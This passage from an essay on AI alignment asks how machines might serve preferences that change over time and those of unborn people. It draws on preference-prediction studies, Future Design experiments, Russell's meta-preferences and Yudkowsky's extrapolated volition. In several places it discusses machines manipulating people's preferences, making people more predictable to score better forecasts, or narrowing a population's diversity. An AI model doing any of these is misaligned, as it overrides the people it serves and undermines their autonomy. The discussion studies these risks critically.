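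According to the same blog post, readers reanalyzed the part of the data that let them account for this, and the effect largely disappeared. But Quoidbach and colleagues had also asked 1,163 people directly how much they had changed as a person and how much they expected to change. Ellenberg's objection doesn't apply to those questions, and the answers still showed the gap.

Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, followed 155 college students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. The students changed considerably more than they had predicted. Part of that gap is probably noise, since anyone's ratings on two days will differ a little even if nothing has changed. On average the students also expected more improvement than they got, and this result is more trustworthy because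 averaging gains and losses cancels out most of the noise. Few students foresaw any decline. Among those followed for a year, the students whose personality ratings fell had predicted a rise of almost 4 points out of 100 but dropped by about 12.

Researchers still disagree about whether older adults underestimate how much they will change. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, used three waves of an American survey, about nine years apart, to check 2,390 people's predictions of how satisfied they would be with their lives. About 38 percent were accurate, 26 percent expected too much change and 36 percent expected too little, so they concluded that most people don't have the illusion. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reanalyzed the survey and concluded the opposite. They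 argued that average satisfaction can hold nearly steady while each person's keeps changing. Both conclusions fit the percentages, because the people who expected too little change were a minority of the whole sample but a majority of those who were wrong. Life satisfaction isn't a preference, so this dispute bears only indirectly on what Ana will want.

People's favorites change more than they expect, so a machine could treat Ana's forecast as less certain than she does. That would widen the range of possibilities, but it wouldn't tell the machine that Ana will take up sailing. In Russell's hotel example, uncertainty gave the machine a good reason to ask Harriet, because she knew whether she wanted the room. Asking Ana at thirty what she will want in her sixties is worth much less, because she doesn't know either.

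### Relatives and digital twins

Doctors face a version of this problem whenever a patient can't speak. Usually a relative decides, trying to choose what the patient would have chosen. In 2006, David Shalowitz and two colleagues reviewed 16 studies that compared such guesses with patients' own answers, and found that the guesses were right 68 percent of the time. Random guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right. Relatives who had discussed treatment with the patient beforehand did no better than other relatives.

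The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed replacing or supplementing these guesses with a Patient Preference Predictor, which would use surveys to find out what people of the patient's age, sex and background usually want. Critics replied that this would treat Margo as a member of a group and ignore her own reasons. In response, Brian Earp and others, including Rid and Wendler, proposed a personalized version in 2024, a language model further trained on the patient's writing and other records of her life. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, compare it to a "digital psychological twin" and answer the published objections.

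They had not finished testing their own prototype. Meanwhile, two of their critics, Starke and Jox, had helped to build a similar one with somewhat different methods, and it was 70.6 percent accurate. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* reports 69.9 percent accuracy for the language model GPT-4 on questions in which people chose between alternatives with different features. It also puts the accuracy of typical caregivers at only 50 percent, so how much more accurate the machines are depends a good deal on which estimate of human accuracy one believes.

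A program could score 70 percent without using any information about the individual, by always answering "refuse" when 70 percent of patients would refuse a treatment. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) describes a more direct test, in which language models were given 20 of a person's moral decisions and had to predict others. The examples made little or no difference to the models' accuracy. A small neural network trained on the same 20 examples got 82 percent right when people had to choose, and 76 percent when they could also be undecided. So the examples contained information about the individual that the language models failed to pick up from a prompt. The further training that Earp and colleagues propose might work better.

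Earp and colleagues also cite a study that used interviews to personalize a language model. The model predicted people's attitudes and values about 85 percent as accurately as the people themselves repeated their answers two weeks later. That is an impressive likeness of someone today, but it is little evidence of how well the same model would do after twenty years.

The problem is worse for patients who can no longer decide because, as Earp and colleagues concede, there may be no right answer on record to compare with the prediction. The patient may never have considered the question, and nobody can ask her now. She may die if doctors withhold treatment, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed her answer. Earp and colleagues suggest testing predictors on people who can still answer, using hypothetical cases, and where possible on people who are about to lose capacity. This seems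 the best available method, but Dresser's complaint about advance directives applies here too, since healthy people are describing what they would want in a condition they have never experienced. Even a perfect score would show only that the model can predict what Margo would have said at fifty, before her illness.

Many of the other objections concern privacy, the strain on families, and whether social media posts show what a person is really like. *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* argues that digital twins don't respect a patient's autonomy. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, presents a dilemma for these models, which Margo's case illustrates. If she wrote to friends about dementia, her family can read the letters, and if she wrote only about mystery novels, a model trained on her letters has little evidence of what she would want. The kidney experiment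 suggests some middle ground, because a pattern in 20 decisions helped to predict other decisions that the person hadn't yet revealed.

Using the model while the patient can still object is more promising. Some commentators have suggested that it draft an advance directive for the patient to correct. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a system under development in Singapore that takes people through different scenarios and learns how their priorities change from one scenario to the next. Corrections are behavior, so they count as evidence of preferences under Russell's third principle.

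None of these tests covers predictions of what a person will want decades later. Researchers could test this with old surveys, by giving a model people's answers from the 1990s and having it predict what the same people said in the 2010s. The model's training data would have to exclude information about the later years. Its errors would give a machine some idea of how far to trust a forecast of what Ana will want at sixty.

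### Speaking for people who don't exist yet

Unborn people have written nothing that a model could be trained on. The approach with the most experimental research is Future Design, which began in Japan in the early 2010s and in which living people play the part of a later generation. *Future design* (Saijo, 2025) reviews a decade of this research.

The first experiment was the game by Kamijo and colleagues in which one member of a group acted as a deputy for the future. They arranged 180 students into 12 chains of five three-person groups, with each group representing a generation. The first group in a chain could take 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen and divide it among themselves. Taking the larger amount cut both options by 900 yen for the next group, and every later group faced the same rule. In chains without a deputy, 7 of 25 groups (28 percent) chose the smaller, sustainable amount. In the other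 chains, one student in each group had to negotiate for the later groups, though that student's pay still came from the current group's money, and 21 of 35 groups (60 percent) chose the smaller amount.

The deputies also seem to have persuaded others. Just over half of the ordinary members in their groups ended up favoring the sustainable option, compared with 28 percent of students in groups without a deputy. But there were only 12 chains, and each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen, so the 60 decisions are weaker evidence than 60 independent ones would be.

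Later trials had mixed results. The table gives the share of sustainable choices that Saijo reports.

| Trial | Method | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in Japan | One of three speaks for the future | 28% | 60% |
| Dhaka, Bangladesh | One of three speaks for the future | About 30% | About 30% |
| Dhaka, modified game | Everyone first plays the next generation, then decides as the present one | About 30% | Over 80% |
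| Nepal | Groups' reasons go on record for later generations | 64% | 85% |

Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo (2017), in *Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and the degree of capitalism in societies*, found that people in rural Bangladesh chose the sustainable option much more often than city dwellers did, and that the deputy had no effect on the city dwellers. They attribute the difference in choices to competitive urban life, but city and countryside differ in many other ways. Another idea is to give parents extra votes to cast for their children, but laboratory tests have not shown that this works.

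Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran an online survey in Taiwan, with 950 valid responses, for *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*. Half of the participants first answered questions that led them to imagine life in a future generation. This raised the probability of preferring a carbon tax to the existing policy by 11 percent. However, no one had to pay the tax, and Kuo and colleagues mention another study in which the same kind of exercise didn't make people more willing to donate to environmental groups.

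These experiments measure whether living people give more weight to the future, but not whether the deputies can judge what future people want. The games couldn't test that ability, because everyone knew that the next group would prefer more money. A machine that consulted such deputies about the valley would be relying on this untested ability.

The Japanese town of Yahaba shows the difference between predicting what future people will need and predicting what they will like. In 2015, residents there imagined that they were living in 2060. They proposed turning a local mountain into a nature park dedicated to Kenji Miyazawa, an author whom the mountain had inspired. In a later exercise, residents proposed higher water charges, which the town then introduced. The people of 2060 will certainly need water, but no one knows whether they will read Miyazawa. The residents were already fond of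 him, so the park proposal may reflect their own tastes.

A language model told to write as a resident of 2106 has the same weakness, because it has learned from what people have written so far. It can produce a convincing character, but researchers can't compare her opinions with those of people alive then. They could partly test this method too, by training a model only on writing from before 1950 and checking how well it predicts the attitudes that surveys recorded in 2000.

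Saijo acknowledges that Future Design also differs from Russell's project in that it doesn't take people's preferences as given, but aims to change how they value the future. He also cites research in which people who saw artificially aged pictures of themselves made more future-oriented decisions. It may be good to influence people this way, but it is a poor way to measure their preferences. If a machine showed Ana a simulated older self and then asked what she wanted, the simulation would partly shape her answer.

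### What a machine can forecast

Some guesses about absent people are much safer than others. Ana at sixty, and whoever lives beside the reservoir in eighty years, will almost certainly want clean water, freedom from disease and a dam that doesn't collapse. People need these things for nearly anything else they might want to do, so a machine can predict that they will want them without knowing what the rest of their lives will be like. Rawls called such things primary goods.

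Suppose the government could strengthen the dam wall or build a marina. The wall would be worth 5 units to every later resident, whatever their tastes. The marina would be worth 8 to each resident who sails and −4 to each who prefers quiet walks. If the share of sailors is p, the marina is worth 8p − 4(1 − p) = 12p − 4 per person, which is positive only if more than a third of the residents sail. The machine can recommend the wall with some confidence, but for the marina it needs a forecast of p, and nothing in the evidence so far suggests that anyone could make a good one eighty years ahead.

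Leaving people room to choose is valuable for a different reason. It helps most when the machine knows least about what they will want. Suppose Ana is equally likely to love walking or sailing at sixty. A shore designed for one of them is worth 10 to her if she loves that one and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 5. A shore where she could do either, a little less well, might be worth 7 whichever she loves. The machine can then let Ana choose instead of predicting her tastes.

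The line between needs and tastes isn't perfectly sharp. The study of frail older people after acute illness found that their wish for comfort and independence lasted better than the importance they gave to a longer life, and Margo's directive put something else ahead of survival. The young Russian heir wanted to limit his later choices because he didn't trust the man he would become. A list of needs also doesn't show how much of one thing to give up for another. Later residents will want both a safe dam and good hospitals, but knowing that isn't enough to decide how to split the budget between them.

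### Forecasts that the machine makes true

The share of sailors that the machine is trying to estimate depends on what the machine recommends. Suppose 60 percent of later residents will sail if the government builds a marina, because children learn on the water and sailing families move in, but only 20 percent will if it doesn't. By the formula above, the marina is worth 12 × 0.6 − 4 = 3.2 per person if the government builds it. If the government doesn't, the marina would have been worth 12 × 0.2 − 4 = −1.6 per person, so the people who live there would on average have disliked it.

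If a machine predicts that a town's residents will be sailors and recommends a marina, its prediction will come true if the town follows the advice. The same is true if it predicts that they will be walkers and advises against the marina. Better data about the residents can't determine which advice to give, because both forecasts would be accurate. The machine can only forecast the residents' future wishes separately for each option. Each option would satisfy the wishes it produces, so the machine still needs a rule for deciding which wishes count.

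Rewarding a machine for accurate forecasts also creates a risk that it will make people more predictable. If Ana, left to herself, walks on half of her Saturdays and sails on the other half, no fixed guess about next Saturday will be right more than 50 percent of the time. A machine that tells her only about sailing might get her to sail nine Saturdays in ten, and predicting sailing every week would then be right 90 percent of the time. This is an influence incentive like those in Carroll and colleagues' model, except that the machine is rewarded for making her predictable, whether or not she is satisfied.

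Researchers can partly test forecasts of what one person will want by sealing a forecast, keeping the machine away from the person, and checking the forecast years later. This at least shows how well the machine predicts people it hasn't influenced. They can't run the same test on the valley, because there is only one valley and the machine's advice will reach everyone who lives there. This is less of a problem for forecasts of needs, since sailors and walkers alike will want the dam to hold. But even the amount of water people need depends on which farms and towns the machine has recommended and how many people they bring to the valley.

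## Fixing today's preferences or leaving them open to revision

If nobody can forecast tastes eighty years ahead, designers could build machines that permanently serve today's preferences. Russell compares this to a constitution that allows no amendments, in a note to the ninth chapter of *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. He imagines people in 2019 who want machines to keep to the preferences of 2019 because they expect the people of 2099 to have shallow, ill-considered ones. He thinks the people of 2099 should be able to override what was built in if they decide to after suitable deliberation, because they and their descendants have to live with the consequences.

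Russell points out that by 2099 the people of 2019 might be long dead, or might be the earlier selves of people still alive. Someone who was twenty in 2019 would be a hundred. Russell gives the same argument for successors and for later selves.

### A constitution without amendments

The argument assumes that people who have to live with a rule should be able to change it. It is strongest against deferring to the dead, who could not notice if a machine disregarded any wishes they had about 2099. It is weaker against deferring to an earlier self. In Parfit's story of the Russian heir, the older man would lose his estates, so the argument seems to favor him over the young socialist he used to be. But the peasants also have to live with the decision, and the argument doesn't determine how much say each of them should have.

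It also limits what the people of 2099 may do, since others will have to live with their decisions. If a majority in 2099 wanted machines to help it enslave a minority, the minority would bear the consequences, and so would children born later. Germany's constitution bars any amendment that would undermine the protection of human dignity, and few people think this wrongs the Germans of today. But the United States Constitution of 1787 also put two clauses beyond amendment until 1808, one of which protected the import of slaves. So there is a case for making a few protections permanent, but people have sometimes protected the wrong things.

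Manipulation is a harder test. Suppose a machine built to serve the preferences of 2019 talks to everybody every day, and by 2099 it has brought them all to share those preferences. They can still override the machine, but nobody wants to. They are also the ones who live with the result, so by the argument's main premise nothing has gone wrong. Only Russell's condition about suitable deliberation could rule this out, and only if it required that people can find out how they got their preferences and can talk to others who don't share them. Otherwise Bob, once converted to conspiracy theories, could meet the condition by deliberating for a year with fellow believers.

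This kind of lock-in could happen without anyone intending it. Language models learn from what people write, people absorb what the models write, and newer models learn from those people. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Tianyi Qiu and three co-authors propose that this loop entrenches the beliefs and values people already have. They tested the idea with simulations and records of how people used OpenAI's GPT models. The diversity of ideas in those records fell suddenly after new versions came out and stayed lower. The timing fits the hypothesis, but a new version can also change who uses a chatbot and what for. The range of ideas in people's chats is also only an indirect measure of their values.

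Choices that can't be undone are a problem even without manipulation. If the reservoir wipes out a species of fish, the people of 2099 can change the machine's objective but can't bring back the fish. A machine that has no fixed preferences and follows whatever living people want each year can still limit later people's choices in this way. Being able to change the objective protects later people only if the machine also considers them before it makes an irreversible choice.

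### Choosing how to change

A machine can't avoid changing people's preferences. Russell notes that every experience modifies them, and that a useful household robot will too. He therefore suggests that machines learn people's meta-preferences about the processes that may change their preferences.

Russell specifies processes because wanting a particular change often amounts to already having the new preference. If Harriet says she wants to want less cake, she already prefers a future in which she eats less of it. She lacks the ability to act on that preference. By contrast, someone can want to travel, join a lively intellectual community or spend time alone thinking, and expect to end up with better preferences without knowing what they will be. Russell calls such processes preference-neutral because one doesn't expect them to change preferences in any particular direction. He compares them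 to running an experiment. Neutrality alone doesn't make a process desirable, since hitting yourself on the head may also be neutral.

Russell concedes that some people will strongly disagree about which processes are neutral. Suppose that, of 1,000 students who spend a few months abroad, 300 come home less religious and 100 more religious. The organizers may have thought the program neutral before seeing these numbers, but religious parents probably suspected otherwise. Because neutrality depends on what can be predicted, a machine that predicts people well will find few neutral processes. It could ignore its forecasts when recommending a trip, but someone would still have to decide which predictable shifts are acceptable.

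Meta-preferences can change as well. Suppose Harriet approves of letting travel and debate change her preferences, then joins a strict sect and comes to believe that both corrupt people. If the machine follows her new meta-preference, it helps to keep her in the sect. If it follows her old one for life, she can never revise her rules for how her preferences may change. Asking how she wants her meta-preferences to change doesn't solve the problem, because her answer to that can change too.

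Even so, meta-preferences give a machine useful guidance about how to behave. For example, Bob may not want the machine's choice of videos to change his mind.

An unborn child has no meta-preferences, so other people choose the processes that form her. Russell suggests letting every high-school student live for a few months in at least two other cultures. He expects people will also want education to make everyone more altruistic, and perhaps to have machines help, and he urges extreme caution. The example of the islanders' groundwater shows one reason for caution. If the ten living islanders have a caring factor of 0.0005, a machine that serves only them lets the water run out. If the machine first raises their caring factor to 0.01, it rations the water. Later people benefit, but the machine has created the preference that justifies its decision.

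Other work tries to say directly which changes are acceptable. Ammann (2023), in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Legitimacy depends on how a change comes about, not on whether the new values are good. For example, someone might come to love jazz after listening to it for weeks because he suspects he is missing something, or because a cult uses drugs and psychological pressure on him. Ammann proposes that such cases differ in how far people direct the process themselves and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. Someone who comes to love jazz because a recommender system keeps playing it falls somewhere in between.

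This standard explains why many people would let a machine nudge Diana off the couch but not convert Bob. Diana can see what the trainer is doing and tell it to stop. But the standard also rules out some changes that almost everyone would welcome, such as making all people peaceful at the press of a button, without asking them. It also fits upbringing poorly, because nobody directs their own early childhood. For people not yet born, it can require at most that they grow up able to question what they were taught.

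### What people would want if they knew more

Another approach is to predict how people would revise their preferences and act on the revised version now. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred would want box B if he knew. Yudkowsky proposes that a very powerful AI do the same for all of humanity. It would work out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we wish we were, and had developed further together. It would then act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree.

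Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A weak, confused preference held by 60 percent of people might not prevail against a strong, clear one held by 10 percent. Preventing something also takes less agreement than steering the world toward a particular outcome. Where the future depends on decisions people haven't yet made, the AI should leave the options open. In an example from Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, if nearly everyone would want the AI to keep them from being killed but people would never agree on pizza toppings, the AI should protect their lives and let them choose their own toppings.

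The proposal is meant to avoid the kind of constitution Russell describes. "If we predictably scream later, the rules change now," Yudkowsky writes, and the process can even replace itself if people's extrapolated wishes favor something else. Arbital asks what the ancient Greeks should have done if they had built such an AI. If they had programmed in their own values, they might have committed the world forever to glorious deaths in battle. An AI that worked out what they would have wanted on reflection might have avoided this.

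But the Greeks might have looked at the AI's plan before switching it on and canceled the project because the plan included no glorious deaths. Yudkowsky makes the same point about Americans in 1800. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to that. He asks whether people in the past should have a veto over the future. Having someone check the plan could prevent a catastrophic programming error, but that person's prejudices may block a real improvement. He considers appointing one broad-minded judge who could see the outcome and answer only yes or no, but he doesn't decide whether this is necessary.

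Extrapolation works best for preference updates, such as correcting Fred's mistake about the boxes. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that when values drift or people deliberately transform them, the later preferences needn't be better informed than the earlier ones. Ana the walker and Ana the sailor could both know every relevant fact. Extrapolating from Ana at thirty might lead to either or neither.

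The unborn don't take part in this process either. Yudkowsky starts from the wishes of the billions of people now alive. He thinks the trillions who may follow could matter more, but he believes that at least some key decisions rightfully belong to the living. Arbital defends the restriction to living people by calling it a simple boundary that everyone in the current political process can accept. If people would on reflection want to give animals or the dead a say, their extrapolated wishes will provide it. The same reply could cover future people, but as on the indirect view, their standing would depend on how much the living cared about them, in this case after learning more.

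Arbital includes small children, who can't take part in politics, partly because they will be present in the future that the AI shapes. That reason suggests going further, since it also applies to children born next year. A reader's comment on the page imagines a woman with many children who demands weight for future generations, and says that no choice of whom to include is obvious enough to end the argument. The best reason for treating a one-year-old differently is that she exists whatever the AI does, whereas the AI's choice may determine which children are born next year. That makes it hard to know whose wishes to extrapolate, but it doesn't show that next year's children matter less.

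Yudkowsky is more cautious about the proposal in his recent work. *Aligned to whom?*, an online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, describes the proposal as an attempt to be fair to everyone, but says people could still argue endlessly over principles and trade-offs. The supplement advises against any plan that would encourage countries to race to build a superintelligence first. Such a race could also lead to lock-in, because the winner could choose whose wishes the machine starts from.

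### Norms for each job

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give up the search for one set of preferences to satisfy. They treat preferences as evidence of people's values and want each AI system to follow norms suited to its job and negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road. A system that writes stories might have to respect a veto by copyright holders, even if most of its users would enjoy copies of protected work.

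A general assistant would be held to the standard of a good assistant, which doesn't presume to know exactly what a person values or pretend that one option is better when two can't be compared. It lets the person's values develop without manipulating them, and it refuses to harm others for that person's sake. If Ana asked such an assistant which of two jobs to take, it would help her understand how each might change her, then leave the choice to her. This approach is sensible for most personal decisions. It is less help to a machine that has to recommend for or against a dam, because the dam will also affect future people, who can't take part in the choice.

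The proposal also makes revision easier, because no single objective governs everything and people can renegotiate the norms for cars without reopening those for hospitals. But the assistant may let values change only in acceptable ways, so the negotiators still have to decide which changes are acceptable.

Future people can't negotiate norms with the living, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow machines to follow norms that people would hypothetically agree to. The researchers think this is necessary anyway because real agreements never cover every case. Whether it helps future people depends on the kind of agreement. If the parties bargain for mutual benefit, future people can expect little because they have almost nothing to offer the living. They do much better if each norm must be one that nobody affected could reasonably reject. For example, people living below a dam in eighty years could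 reasonably reject a norm that let its builders save money on a weak wall. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean toward this second kind of agreement, though they leave the details open.

Even then, imagined agreement protects needs better than tastes, since no one can say whether later residents would reject a marina. It also doesn't settle whether to build the dam. A girl who will be born only if the government builds it can hardly object to the dam itself, though she can object to a weak wall if the government could have built a stronger one without preventing her birth.

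### Taking turns

When people can't agree on one outcome, a machine can satisfy different people at different times. Klassen and colleagues want to judge a machine by how well each person has fared over a whole sequence of decisions. Their formal scheme measures how well things have gone for each person up to certain times, then combines the measurements into one score. The designer can choose to check only at the end, at regular intervals or after every decision. Checking only at the end would let a machine neglect someone for years and make up for it later. This may be acceptable for restaurant bookings, but not if the person might die before the machine makes up for the neglect.

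The scheme takes the number of people, n, as given, which is a problem when some of them haven't been born yet. In the example of five friends who eat out together, the machine multiplies together the number of times each friend has had a favorite kind of food. Someone who hasn't been born has had zero such meals, so including her makes the product zero whichever restaurant the machine books. The designer could leave her out until she is born, but then n would depend on who is born.

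Suppose each of the five friends has had a favorite twice in ten meals, for a score of 2<sup>5</sup> = 32. A sixth friend who shares a favorite with one of them would raise the score to 64. If the machine records the same results as fractions of all meals, the score is 0.2<sup>5</sup> = 0.00032 without the sixth friend and 0.000064 with her, so adding her lowers it. The choice between counts and fractions doesn't affect the ranking for a fixed group, but when the group can change, it determines whether adding a person counts as an improvement, much as the zero point of a utility scale does.

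Klassen and colleagues also warn that people with similar preferences may be easier to satisfy, so a machine could gain by making a population less diverse, for example by influencing individuals or demographics. A machine that shared out the valley fairly among its residents might therefore do best by attracting only people who sail.

Turn-taking still suits decisions that come up repeatedly. A town can hold the festivals one generation likes for thirty years, then switch to those the next generation prefers, so both get their turn while they are alive to enjoy it. Turn-taking doesn't work for the dam unless someone can take it down.

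### What it costs to keep options open

The obvious fallback is to avoid decisions that later people can't reverse. Later people can then choose for themselves, so they don't have to take part in any agreement beforehand, but keeping their options open burdens people alive now.

Suppose a permanent dam is worth 300 units to the living, compared with leaving the valley as it is. A removable dam is worth only 180 to them because it is more expensive. Later residents are equally likely to want the reservoir, which would be worth 300 to them, or the river back, in which case a permanent dam would leave them 500 units worse off. This example sets aside who the later residents will be and assumes that they can build a dam or take down a removable one at no cost.

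| Plan | Living people | Later people (expected) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent dam | 300 | 0.5 × 300 − 0.5 × 500 = −100 | 200 |
| No dam for now | 0 | 0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 0 = 150 | 150 |
| Removable dam | 180 | 0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 0 = 150 | 330 |

Waiting keeps every option open but is the worst plan overall, because the living go without electricity they need. The removable dam is best. The living lose 120 units and later people gain 250, so a machine that counts both groups equally recommends it. A machine that serves only the living recommends it only if they give later people's gains more than 0.48 of the weight they give their own. Real choices may offer nothing like a removable dam. The loss of a species, for example, can't easily be made reversible. Leaving the river alone can also close off options, such as the town that would have grown up around the electricity.

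The value of an option also depends on how likely people are to use it. Suppose that growing up beside the water makes later residents 90 percent likely to want the reservoir, whichever dam the government builds. The permanent dam is then worth 0.9 × 300 − 0.1 × 500 = 220 to them, and the removable one 0.9 × 300 = 270. With the living included, the totals are 520 and 450, so the machine now recommends the permanent dam. It predicts that few people will want to undo the decision, but only because the decision will shape what they want. A designer who wants to leave later residents a real choice would have to protect the option even when the machine correctly predicts that they won't miss it.
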